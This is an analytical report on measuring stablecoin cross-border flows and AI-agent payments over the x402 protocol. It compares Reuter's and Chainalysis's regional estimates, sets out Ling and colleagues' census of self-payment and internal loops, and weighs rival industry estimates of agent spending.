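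For 2024, Reuter counted about 138 million stablecoin transfers worth $2,019 billion. Private wallets were on at least one side of 72 per cent of this volume. Wallets in North America sent $417 billion to other regions and received $363 billion from them, a net outflow of $54 billion. Flows were largest relative to GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 7.7 per cent. Even the gross regional figures are a little uncertain. Adding outflows and internal flows gives Reuter's headline figure of $633 billion for North America, but the same sum for Asia and the Pacific is $604 billion, while the abstract gives $519 billion.

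The best evidence that Reuter's regions are meaningful comes from outside his model, from the failure in March 2023 of several American banks that served exchanges and stablecoin issuers, among them Silicon Valley Bank. Flows from the wallets he placed in North America fell by almost ten standard deviations relative to those from other regions, then recovered over the following weeks. If he had assigned wallets badly, the shock would have appeared in every region. This supports his identification of North American senders, though not the size of the net outflow.

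### Two estimates of the same flows

Chainalysis, a blockchain data firm, maps the same flows by a different method. It counts transfers between exchanges and allocates them to countries by the location of visitors to each exchange's website. Suppose 70 per cent of one exchange's visitors are in country X and 30 per cent in Y, while a second exchange's visitors are split equally between X and Z. If 100 moves from the first exchange to the second, Chainalysis records 35 as staying within X, 35 as going from X to Z, 15 from Y to X and 15 from Y to Z. The method assumes that the average transfer size is the same in every country and that customers do not disguise their location. The first assumption looks wrong, because Reuter found an average transfer of $35,016 in North America and $11,493 in Asia and the Pacific.

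The two totals for 2024 are fairly close, at $2,019 billion and $1,730 billion. Reuter attributes the difference to which blockchains and transfers each total covers. He also compared the daily figures for weekdays only.

| Correlation between the two data sets, 2024 | Gross outflows | Net flows |
|---|---|---|
| Africa and the Middle East | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Europe | 0.96 | 0.35 |
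| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| North America | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The estimates agree about when a region sends out a lot of money, but hardly at all about when Africa or Latin America sends out more than it receives. For money that passes through private wallets on its way between exchanges, they even differ in direction, with Chainalysis finding a net flow into North America and Reuter a net flow out. Reuter doubts the Chainalysis figure because it conflicts with his own two figures and with Chainalysis's figure for direct transfers. But his two figures rely on the same model, so only one independent estimate supports him.

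Estimates of a country's flows can depend heavily on how holders are assigned to countries, as they do for China. Reuter estimates that Binance is the most important exchange in China, but users there can reach it only through software that hides their location, so they appear to Chainalysis to be elsewhere. Reuter puts gross flows into and out of China at $153 billion, while Chainalysis puts them at $28 billion. Their figures for net inflows are about $18 billion and $0.18 billion, respectively. Reuter's net figure adds up only the sources from which Chinese wallets received more than they sent. Subtracting all of his outflows from all of his inflows gives $15 billion.

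Net flows are more fragile than totals for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a region sends out 100 more than it receives, so the other four together receive 100 more than they send. Suppose also that a model gives each wallet the right region with probability 0.65 and each of the four wrong ones with probability 0.0875. The estimate for the region will then be

0.65 × 100 − 0.0875 × 100 ≈ 56.

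The total volume is still correct, but the net flow has shrunk by almost half. If Reuter's errors followed this pattern, North America's true net outflow would be nearer $96 billion than $54 billion. But his errors are less even. The model placed 11.8 per cent of the African and Middle Eastern wallets in North America, but only 3.6 per cent of the North American wallets in Africa and the Middle East. Reuter suggests that many of the wallets moved to North America belong to emigrants who chose names from their home country, in which case the model was right and the label was wrong. He may be right, but if the model was wrong, the bias could be in either direction. North America's net outflow would disappear if 13 per cent of its recorded outflow came from wallets elsewhere and no other error offset this.

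A complete ledger that doesn't identify holders therefore gives a fairly reliable figure for the volume of transfers, though this includes an unknown amount that people move between their own wallets. An estimate of the net flow across a boundary is only as reliable as the assignment of wallets to each side. The figures also go out of date quickly. The IMF's *Understanding Stablecoins* (Bechara, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) reports that stablecoin issuance doubled in two years, mainly because of crypto trading. The IMF's *How Stablecoins Can Improve Payments and Global Finance* (2025) calls for better data on holdings and cross-border flows.

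Reuter's method would be harder to apply to AI agents. He excluded certain trading bots because they behave so differently from the wallets he trained his model on that it would probably have put them in the wrong region. Agents that pay at any hour of the day also lack the nightly drop in activity that a model could use to infer their region.

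## The x402 census: which agent payments reach an outside party

To tell whether a stablecoin transfer crossed a border, Reuter had to guess where each wallet's owner lived. For payments between AI agents, the first question is whether the payer and the recipient are the same party. This can be tested on a large scale for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests with stablecoins, because its payments are publicly recorded. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. Most of the payments moved money between wallets that appear to be linked.

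### How an x402 payment works

The protocol takes its name from a code in the web's own standards, 402 "Payment Required", which had lain almost unused. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs $0.001. As Coinbase describes the usual sequence:

1. The agent sends the weather server an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies that it requires payment and states the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
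3. The agent signs a message authorising a transfer of $0.001 to that address, and repeats the request with the message attached.
4. The server passes the message to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. If the message is valid, the server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer and reports the result, and the server sends the forecast.

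The signed message follows a standard proposed by Kim, Britz and Knott (2020) in *ERC-3009*, which lets someone other than the payer cover "gas", the fee a blockchain charges for each transaction. In x402 the facilitator pays the gas, so the agent needs only stablecoins. According to Cloudflare, whose software supports x402, the facilitator never holds the money. The protocol's project page, Coinbase's *x402*, sets out the principle that neither the facilitator nor the seller can move funds except as the payer intended.

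When the transfer goes through, the stablecoin's program on the blockchain emits a marker called AuthorizationUsed. In Ethereum's specification, the marker holds the signer's address and a one-time number, and the accompanying transfer record adds the recipient and the amount. Neither record shows whether the server delivered the forecast, so a server that took the money and returned an empty page would leave the same trace. In double-entry accounting, the blockchain therefore supplies the entry for the payment, but the matching entry for the service could come only from the server's log.

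### Which transfers are x402 payments

The web exchange that makes a transfer an x402 payment happens off the blockchain, and other applications also use signed authorisations, so Ling and colleagues had to choose a rule to identify x402 payments. They counted a USDC (USD Coin) transfer if it had the AuthorizationUsed marker and a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. The next table compares their rule with looser and stricter ones over the same 280 days.

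| What is counted on Base | Transfers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever relayed an authorised transfer | not stated | $42.3 billion |
| All authorised USDC transfers | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Authorised transfers submitted by listed facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Those that paid a service in Coinbase's public catalogue | not stated | $13.3 million |

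The broadest rule gives a total almost a thousand times the adopted one, because the relaying addresses also move company funds and trades unrelated to x402. Requiring the marker removes most of the excess. Also requiring a listed facilitator removes only 2.5 per cent of the remaining transfers but 94 per cent of their value, which reduces the dollar total by a factor of seventeen. The excluded transfers average about $204 each, and those that remain average 32 cents.

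No official register of facilitators exists, so Ling and colleagues combined two lists maintained by different organisations. The lists agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, and the thirtieth handled about 0.01 per cent of the settlements. A facilitator that nobody has noticed would still be missing from both lists, and so from the census. Coinbase's publicity provides a rough outside check. Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions and $28 million on Base and another blockchain, Solana. The census credits the same facilitator with 87.7 million settlements worth $28.2 million on the two chains. The values agree closely, and the counts may differ only because Coinbase's figure is more recent.

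Solana has no equivalent of the marker, so Ling and colleagues counted every USDC transfer there whose fee a listed facilitator had paid. They found 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million, which they treat as an upper bound and keep separate from the Base total. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a shorter list of 21 facilitators for Base and matched the payer, recipient and amount in each payment instruction to the transfer that followed. They found 11.64 million settlements worth $639,049 over 30 days, from data they collected on 3 August 2026. They interpret this as a market of repeated small purchases from many sellers, but they did not test whether the 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers were separate parties.

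### Why tests for fake trading fail on machines

In wash trading, a trader buys from himself to make a market look busy. Investigators of crypto exchanges detect it by signs such as identical amounts, machine-like timing, wallets funded together by one source, and groups that trade only with each other. Ling and colleagues argue that most of these signs are useless for agent payments because honest agents show them too.

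- An agent that buys data is a program, so constant activity at regular intervals is normal.
- Sellers charge fixed prices per request, so a million payments of exactly $0.001 may be a million real purchases.
- Companies that manage wallets for other people's agents often top them all up from one account.
- A plain stablecoin payment has no market price to compare it with, so tests for suspicious prices have nothing to work on.

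Payments at perfectly fixed intervals may come from a script that serves no demand, since demand usually varies. But a scheduled agent that fetches a price every ten seconds would produce the same pattern, so timing is only a partial sign.

An honest facilitator passes a payment to the seller, and no step in the protocol sends the seller's receipts back to whoever funded the buyer. Ling and colleagues therefore test for what they call value closure. They group linked wallets into clusters and check whether the money in a payment ends up with someone outside the payer's cluster or circulates within it.

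For example, suppose an operator puts $50 into each of ten wallets. The wallets make 50,000 one-cent payments to a "hub", a wallet that collects receipts, and the hub sends the $500 back to the operator. The blockchain shows 50,000 settlements, but the operator has the $500 it started with. If the hub had belonged to an unrelated weather service, the same payments would have cost the operator $500.

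### Building the clusters

The test's accuracy depends on how well wallets are grouped. Ling and colleagues link wallets that received their money from the same source, often in the same fixed amount, or whose addresses share a deliberately chosen ending that is very unlikely to arise by chance. They then trace three kinds of transfer around each large hub: x402 settlements, transfers that fund wallets, and "sweeps", in which a hub sends its receipts onward.

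Linking wallets by common funding alone would produce many false links. A custodial wallet provider keeps the keys to its customers' wallets, and a thousand unrelated customers who received their first dollars from its treasury would look like one operator. Crypto exchanges cause the same problem, since strangers withdraw coins from the same address. Ling and colleagues accept a common source as a link only if it sends money almost exclusively to one group of payers and their hub. They never link wallets through exchanges or through the bridges that carry tokens between blockchains.

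This precaution protects exchange customers from false accusations, but it also lets manipulators evade the test. Three wallets that made 27.1 million payments in November 2025 had received their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate. The funding rule did not connect them to anyone, and Ling and colleagues caught them only because each wallet was paying itself. If the owner had instead paid a second set of wallets, also funded through an exchange, the payments would probably have passed as transfers between unconnected parties.

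### Three tiers

Each settlement falls into one of three tiers. The counts and average payments below are calculated from the shares and totals that Ling and colleagues report.

| Tier | What the blockchain shows | Settlements | Share of count | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | $0.82 |
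| Internal | Payer and recipient share a cluster, but some money leaves it | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | No cluster links payer and recipient | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | $0.63 |

Almost all of the fictitious tier is self-payment, which makes up 20.13 per cent of all settlements. The three wallets from November account for 98 per cent of the self-payment, and they stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November 2025. The rest of the tier comes from four clusters whose hubs received a total of $779,489 and returned all of it to wallets in the same cluster.

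Most of the payments are in the internal tier, which a few operators dominate. The largest cluster belongs to the service lnpay. Its funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $50 or $40 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's hub and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and sent 98.34 per cent of it back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 left the cluster, the payments count as internal rather than fictitious.

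Ling and colleagues also compute an inflation factor, a cluster's total settlements divided by the number that ended outside it. A cluster that linked the services t54 and lucyos made 29.5 million settlements, of which 272,779 reached an outsider, so its factor is about 108. The ainalyst cluster has a factor of about 7,800, and its hub got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

Payments that loop on the blockchain can still have real customers behind them, which weakens the case for calling them internal. Suppose a custodial provider also sells data. Its customers pay it by card, it tops up their agents' wallets, the agents buy data from it, and it uses the proceeds to refill the wallets. The blockchain would show money moving in a circle, although outsiders had paid real dollars for real data. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this, compare such payments to entries in a payment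 processor's own books, and make no claim about what the operators intended. The possibility matters in practice because their source for the claim that custodial providers ordinarily fund many wallets from one treasury is lnpay's own product page.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that many customers are behind lnpay's wallets. Ling and colleagues measured the daily rhythm of payers on a scale where 0 means equal activity at every hour. Unclustered payers of advertised services had a median of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers. lnpay's hub as a whole scored 0.010. Customers spread over all time zones would also produce a flat total, but the individual payers in the clusters were nearly flat too, as they would be if scripts ran them.

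The same objection applies to the four closed clusters, even though Ling and colleagues call them fictitious. Card payments and bank transfers are just as invisible when a loop is perfectly closed as when it is nearly closed. The case for calling self-payments fictitious is much stronger, because the payer and the seller are the same wallet. How the four clusters are classified makes little difference, because they account for about 1 per cent of the settlements.

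The three largest internal clusters each show at least one sign of common control besides common funding, such as receipts returning to the funder or wallets that began paying on the same day. If every internal cluster without a second sign consisted of independent customers, the fictitious and internal tiers together would fall from 84.98 to 72.38 per cent of settlements by count. If Ling and colleagues were wrong only about lnpay, the figure would be 61.90 per cent, so in either case most x402 settlements on Base would still have stayed within one cluster.

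### How much independent commerce there was

Ling and colleagues put independent commerce over the 280 days somewhere between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The upper figure is everything outside the fictitious tier, so it gives the internal clusters the full benefit of the doubt:

44.12 − 23.86 = 20.26 million dollars.

Without the internal clusters, the ceiling falls to the $12.84 million in the unattributed tier. The lower estimate is the part of that amount that reached services that sellers list in Coinbase's public catalogue. The rest went to addresses not in the catalogue, which may belong to private services or to people receiving money from friends.

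The catalogue shows that the visible market is thin. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 payment addresses, since two sellers had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a demand for payment. The low figure of $187,861 is therefore believable as the income of the services one can name. It is only 1.4 per cent of the $13.3 million that all catalogued services received. Nearly all of the rest came from wallets in the same cluster as the seller.

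Both ends of the range are uncertain. The lower figure, $187,861, includes payments where the cluster rules find no link between buyer and seller, but the two may still be linked. A seller who bought from himself with money withdrawn from an exchange would be included, so the true amount of independent commerce in the catalogue could be smaller. The upper figure covers only USDC payments on Base through the listed facilitators. Coinbase also supports other tokens and another method of authorising payments, which the census's marker would not detect.

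Ling and colleagues also examined how payers in the unattributed tier behaved. Seven people judged a sample of 500 payers by their records, and three statistical models trained on the 438 clear verdicts flagged 87.82 per cent of the tier's 457,400 payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is the weakest result in the study, and Ling and colleagues keep it out of their main figures. If the judges mistook honest automation for fakery, the models were trained on that mistake. The percentage is also a share of payers, so it does not show how much of the $12.84 million is doubtful.

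### Why the count stopped measuring adoption

Ling and colleagues estimate, from 39 transactions on one day in June, that repeating all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in gas, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A larger sample, spread over facilitators and months, gave $142,996, which is probably closer to the true figure because gas was cheaper in the months when most of the settlements occurred. Either sum is small, and the facilitators paid it. An operator moving money among its own wallets needed only enough stablecoins to keep the loop going, and it got those back.

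The dollar total is as easy to fake as the count. A wallet that sends $1 to itself a million times produces $1 million of recorded volume without losing a cent. This is why the fictitious tier accounts for a fifth of the settlements but more than half of the value.

Operators also had reasons to inflate the count. The website x402scan ranks services by completed transactions, and promoters of several crypto tokens cite high transaction numbers as a reason to buy the tokens. Coinbase's facilitator adds a service to the catalogue after settling a payment for it, so a new seller has a reason to buy from itself at least once. Coinbase cites its transaction count to customers as proof that the system works at scale. Yet even if every unattributed settlement on Base had passed through Coinbase, they would make up less than a quarter of the 86.9 million settlements it handled there.

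Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks something useful may stop doing so once people make it a target. The number of x402 settlements might have tracked the number of purchases if each settlement had cost the buyer something and had not helped anyone place in a ranking. When settlements are free and a high count brings attention, the count depends on how much operators value that attention.

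The monthly figures fit this account. Settlements soared in the last quarter of 2025 while the number of wallets making them fell.

| Month | Paying wallets | Settlements per wallet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

The dates of the largest jumps make it unlikely that a few honest heavy users produced this pattern. Daily settlements rose by almost 2 million when the self-paying wallets started in November and fell by about 1.8 million when they stopped. A new version of the protocol, announced on 11 December, had no visible effect. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging for settlements, and the daily count dropped by about 684,000. This drop looks like good evidence that much of the volume existed because it was free, though some operators were closing their wallets in the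 same weeks and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

Coinbase charges $0.001 per on-chain transaction after the first 1,000 each month. At that rate, lnpay's payments would have cost about $31,500 in fees, several times the $6,917 that did not return to its funder. A fee of this size discourages loops of tens of millions of payments, but a million settlements would still cost about $1,000.

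Settlements rose by about 395,000 a day in June 2026, the last large movement in the series, and Ling and colleagues traced the rise to a single payer and a single recipient. Soon afterwards, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements, or about 388,000 a day. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the two wallets were still trading in July, they could account for most of what Jin and colleagues took for a broad market.

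More public records don't necessarily help, because they may be just as cheap to produce. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public registry where agents list themselves and collect customer ratings. On Base, 90.6 per cent of the reviewers showed signs of coordinated fake accounts, and the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about a quarter of a cent. A good review therefore gives a compiler very little evidence that the payment it accompanies is real.

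Honest sellers, meanwhile, have a reason to settle payments in a way that lowers the count. x402 announced a "batch settlement" scheme on its *Writing* page on 11 May 2026. According to x402's documentation, a buyer deposits money once in an on-chain channel and signs a voucher for each request, and the money moves later in batches. x402 describes each voucher as a running IOU that the seller can check without consulting the blockchain. An agent that buys 1,000 forecasts at $0.001 each might leave one deposit and one withdrawal on the blockchain instead of 1,000 settlements. As more sellers switch, the blockchain will record fewer payments than took place. An operator who wants a high count can still settle each payment separately.

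Netting hides still more of what agents owe each other. Circle, which issues USDC, offers a service that settles only net positions. If one agent owes another $100 and is owed $95, the transfer may be only $5. The current account records gross flows, so compilers would need to get the $100 and the $95 from Circle's own books.

### Value closure and residence

Value closure looks like a boundary test, and it can help establish residence. A compiler has to know which wallets make up one transactor before assigning that transactor to an economy, and the clusters are an attempt to identify those wallets. But the two tests can give different results for the same payment, because residence ignores common ownership. For example, an Italian subsidiary's purchases from its Swedish parent count as imports.

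| Payment | Value closure | External account of the agent economy |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's agent pays that operator's own hub, and both belong to the agent economy | Internal | Domestic, so left out |
| An agent pays a data service that its own principal runs in the human economy | Internal | Crosses the boundary |
| An agent pays an unrelated agent | Reaches an outside party | Domestic, so left out |
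| An agent pays an unrelated human-run business | Reaches an outside party | Crosses the boundary |
| A person pays an unrelated human-run business through x402 | Reaches an outside party | Has nothing to do with the agent economy |

The tests agree only on the first and fourth payments. A compiler who used the $12.84 million in the unattributed tier as the agent economy's imports would wrongly include trade between agents and purchases by people, and would leave out real purchases from principals, which a national statistician would count.

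The tests also differ in how they treat money that comes back. If a German firm buys machines for 100 from an Italian firm and the Italian firm later buys chemicals for 100 from Germany, the money has returned to Germany, and both countries record exports and imports of 100. The trade is real, and both firms can show that the goods were delivered. The x402 records contain only the payments, so returning money is the best available sign that nothing was sold. A seller's delivery log is better evidence where one exists, and Ling and colleagues name confirmation of delivery as one way to establish that a payment was for something real.

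Two colluding operators could also defeat value closure by paying each other. Suppose each has its own wallets and source of funds and sends the other $1,000 a day for services that neither provides. Every payment reaches a party outside the payer's cluster, but neither operator loses anything.

The compiler's choice of boundary can matter more than any of this. If he counts lnpay's 337 paying wallets as residents of the agent economy and its hub as an outsider, the agent economy imports $415,765 of services, but those imports disappear if he counts the hub as a resident too. If the payment log is his only source, errors and omissions are zero either way, so they can't reveal that he has put the hub on the wrong side.

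The census does not separate agents from people. Coinbase presents x402 as a way for both to pay, such as a reader unlocking an article or an agent buying data during a task, and both kinds of payment leave the same marker on the blockchain. The range from $187,861 to $20.26 million is therefore an estimate of how much x402 money passed between independent parties on Base, not of how much agents spent. Other tests of the payer give different answers about the agents' share.

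## Rival estimates of how much AI agents spend

Published estimates of the size of the agent economy range from about $5,000 to $3 billion a month. The publishers count different things, and nearly all of them sell something to companies that hope to do business with agents.

### Who publishes the figures

Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, gives one of the higher totals for the payment protocol x402. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, reports Keyrock's total as over $73 million across 176 million payments, and ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* dates the payments to May 2025 through April 2026. Keyrock produced its report with Coinbase, which built x402; Tempo, which co-wrote another payment protocol; and Virtuals, whose platform hosts AI agents.

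Visa, which earns its money from card payments, paid for a study with the data firm Artemis. The study estimates that x402 payments up to 21 April 2026 totaled about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions, excluding wash trades and tests. It concludes that cards suit the larger purchases agents make for people. It also gives the average x402 payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply almost 14 cents, so the lower figure may describe the typical payment.

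a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days, around March 2026. The protocol's website, x402.org, reported $24 million. Data from the analytics firm Allium showed $3 million on-chain, and Artemis's filter for wash trading cut this to $1.6 million. a16z crypto belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in crypto companies, and it argues that the infrastructure matters more than the small total. By April 2026 x402 had recorded about $50 million since its launch, according to Vaughn (2026), in *The 0.0001% Problem*. Vaughn also gives the number of payments that x402 reported for 30 days, 75.41 million.

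Low estimates can help a seller too. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, finds very little spending by agents and ends by calling for more monitoring of their payments. He works for TRM Labs, which sells compliance tools. Bitquery, in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), attributes almost none of that money to AI agents and invites readers to check this with its own data service. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that Chainalysis, which also sells blockchain data, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. The largest figure, $36 billion a year, comes from Forsy, a start-up that builds software for AI agents. Yang (2026) relays it in *Machine Economy Rising*, written for the market research firm PitchBook.

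| Source | Period | Blockchains | What it counts | Value | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, via a16z crypto and Vaughn | 30 days | – | x402 payments | $24 million | 75.41 million |
| Allium, via a16z crypto | 30 days, about March 2026 | – | x402 payments found on-chain | $3 million | – |
| Artemis, via a16z crypto | The same 30 days | – | The same, without wash trades | $1.6 million | – |
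| Keyrock (Harvey) | May 2025 to April 2026 | – | x402 payments | $73 million | 176 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | x402 payments, without wash trades and tests | $15.0 million | 109.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base, Solana | USDC payments through listed facilitators | $53.2 million | 186.2 million |
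| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | USDC payments through listed facilitators | $0.64 million | 11.64 million |
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million | 198.9 million |
| Chainalysis (Grigera Naón) | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Base | x402 payments | – | Over 138 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum, Optimism | All USDC payments by signed authorisation | $2.59 billion | 18.3 million |
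| Forsy (Yang) | Annual rate, July 2026 | None | "Agent GDP", a modelled value | $36 billion | – |

Estimates that count the same thing mostly agree. Ling and colleagues' $53.2 million and TRM's $52.7 million differ by 1 per cent, although TRM covers an additional blockchain and several more months. The totals may be this close partly because Ling and colleagues' Solana figure is an upper bound. Vaughn's $50 million is also similar. Keyrock's $73 million is almost 40 per cent above TRM's total, although it covers fewer payments over a shorter period. The choice of token can't explain the difference, because 98.6 per cent of Keyrock's payments were in USDC.

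The x402.org row may be out of date. Ling and colleagues found 25.3 million settlements on Base between January and late June 2026, and 49.5 million on Solana in their whole 280 days. The total of 74.8 million is less than x402.org claimed for a single month, so the claim can't describe a month in early 2026 unless other blockchains carried an enormous number of payments. It fits November 2025 much better, when Base alone had 64.3 million settlements and the three self-paying wallets were active. Self-payments in the whole census came to about $23 million, so if the website was still showing a total from that month, nearly all of its $24 million was money that wallets had sent to themselves.

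### A bridge among the agent payments

Shops, trading venues and anyone else can use the same type of signed authorisation as x402, and Bitquery counted every USDC payment made this way. Xiong and colleagues, who used the same marker, treat such a count as an upper bound on x402. That bound can be very loose. In Bitquery's August total, Arbitrum, one of five blockchains covered, carried under 2 per cent of the payments but 90 per cent of the dollars. On Arbitrum, 97.5 per cent of the money went to a single contract, CctpExtension, which passes USDC to Circle's system for moving coins between blockchains.

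Suppose someone moves $10,000 in USDC from Arbitrum to Base. She signs one authorisation, the contract takes the coins, and she receives $10,000 on Base. Bitquery's measure includes the $10,000, although she has bought nothing and still owns the money. An external account would not record the transfer.

Without that contract, the August total falls from $2.59 billion to $317 million. Much of the rest is not agents' spending either. On Polygon, a trading venue received $87.4 million of the chain's $136.5 million. On Ethereum, the median payment was $72.16, and Bitquery found only 92 payments that looked like they came from agents.

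Estimates for Base alone also depend on which payments are counted. Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments worth $35.9 million there in August. That is 56 times the value Jin and colleagues found in the 30 days to the start of that month, for a similar number of payments. Their count covers only payments through 105 known facilitator addresses, while Bitquery's total includes about $7 million collected by a merchant checkout system. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) used an even narrower rule, following a single settlement contract on Base, and found 432,913 payments worth $130,171, most of it from one day of circular transfers.

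Lists of facilitators also cause recording errors, because addresses change. Bitquery found that the address publicly labelled as Coinbase's facilitator settled nothing on Base in July and August, while 20 wallets funded from one unidentified source relayed nine in ten payments. Jin and colleagues' list evidently covered that traffic, since they counted more payments than Bitquery did a month later.

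### Filters for fake trade

Artemis looks for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money round in a circle. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis marked an average of 63.94 per cent of x402 payments as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90.21 per cent on one day. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that projects can't design around them, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from checking the result. Ling and colleagues published their rules, which makes them easier to check and to evade.

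The two methods disagree about how much real trade there was. Ling and colleagues left some payments on Base unattributed, and these plus all payments on Solana total 70 million. Visa and Artemis kept 109.6 million, over a period that ended two months earlier. Payments on Polygon may explain some of the difference. If they don't, Artemis accepted about 40 million payments that Ling and colleagues would classify as an operator paying its own hub.

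Chainalysis counts differently again. Roy, in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, describes Chainalysis's earlier figure as transactions by wallets "interacting with" x402, which could include other things those wallets did. Roy also reports Chainalysis's finding that payments above $1 carry 95 per cent of the value, while Grigera Naón reports that more than 87 per cent of payments are below 10 cents. Misclassifying a few thousand large payments would therefore change the dollar total much more than misclassifying millions of small ones.

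Grigera Naón sees repeat funding as a sign that developers are making agents part of everyday work. About 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 per cent a year earlier. But long-lived wallets are weak evidence of real customers, because an operator who pays himself in a loop also refills his wallets. In Ling and colleagues' census, the median payer in the fictitious tier was active over 220 days, compared with 16 days for payers of advertised services.

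### TRM's test for an agent

Hodge starts with the $52.7 million that went through known facilitators and removes three kinds of payment that he considers unlikely to be commerce:

- payments from an address to itself;
- bulk flows from one or two payers;
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

This leaves $25.62 million. The screens removed about $27 million. Self-payments on Base were about $23 million by Ling and colleagues' figures, so the other two screens probably removed little money.

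Neither of those screens works well against an operator with many wallets. The lnpay hub, for example, would pass as a seller with 337 buyers. The ten-buyer rule also excludes most small sellers. According to Bitquery, 79,301 of the 80,642 sellers that took a payment on Base in July took fewer than ten payments, so they can't have had ten buyers that month. Excluding them hardly changes the dollar total, because most of them earned almost nothing.

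Hodge then asks which of the remaining payers are agents. Under his permissive test, a payer counts as an agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. His strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either paid more than one seller or appears in ERC-8004, the public registry of agents. Agents account for 7.5 per cent of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million, under the permissive test, and 0.6 per cent, or about $154,000, under the strict test.

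Hodge also reports that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Over the sixteen months, the strict total averages about $9,600 a month and the permissive total about $120,000, so the monthly range seems to be based on the strict test.

The requirement that amounts vary excludes more payers than any other test. Hodge reasons that an agent explores different services and products, while an address that always pays the same price is probably a script. He acknowledges that the requirement may exclude single-purpose agents.

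| Payer | AI agent? | Permissive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys from several data services for three months | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Buys from several data services for one week | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Buys the same $0.001 forecast every morning for a year | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Books hotel rooms | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Unlocks articles from several newspapers, at various prices, for three months | No, a reader | Pass | Pass |
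| Sends texts to one translation service that charges by the word | No, a scheduled script | Pass | Fail, unless registered |

The true share could lie outside the two figures that Hodge presents as bounds. It could be above 7.5 per cent, because the permissive test omits agents that pay a fixed price or spend more than a dollar at a time, or below 0.6 per cent, because the strict test can count people as agents.

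Blockchain data give some reason to doubt that varied prices indicate an agent exploring. Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days at 183,820 different prices, all to the same address. A service that charges by the length of each request would produce that pattern, whether an AI agent or a simple script sent the requests. Since x402 sellers state the price, a wide range of prices may reflect how the seller charges. TRM would probably have screened out this wallet as a bulk flow, but smaller customers of the same kind of service would pass the permissive test.

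Ling and colleagues treat fixed tiny payments as normal for honest agents. They also found that 95 per cent of payers on Solana sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to one recipient. If TRM is right, few of those payers are agents. One funder also supplied the first money for 57 per cent of all Solana payers, so a single operator probably created many of the 95 per cent. These figures therefore don't show how many honest agents stay with one seller.

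The registry doesn't resolve the question either. Hodge notes that most participants don't declare who owns their agents, and that anyone can register a script. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agents, but only 40,591 were on Base, while 238,206 were on BNB Smart Chain, which TRM's payment data do not cover.

Other definitions would give different totals. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security firm, defines an agentic payment as one that an autonomous software agent starts and settles for a user, with no human involved at the moment of payment. The daily forecast meets this definition. Whether the translation script meets it depends on how much independence "autonomous" implies, and that independence can't be determined from a payment record.

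### Payments that no blockchain records

An agent that books a flight will often use its principal's card. Visa calls such purchases "macro commerce" and tiny payments between programs "micro commerce". It says macro commerce fits existing card systems well. Card networks process these purchases, but they have no public ledger that an outsider could use to count them.

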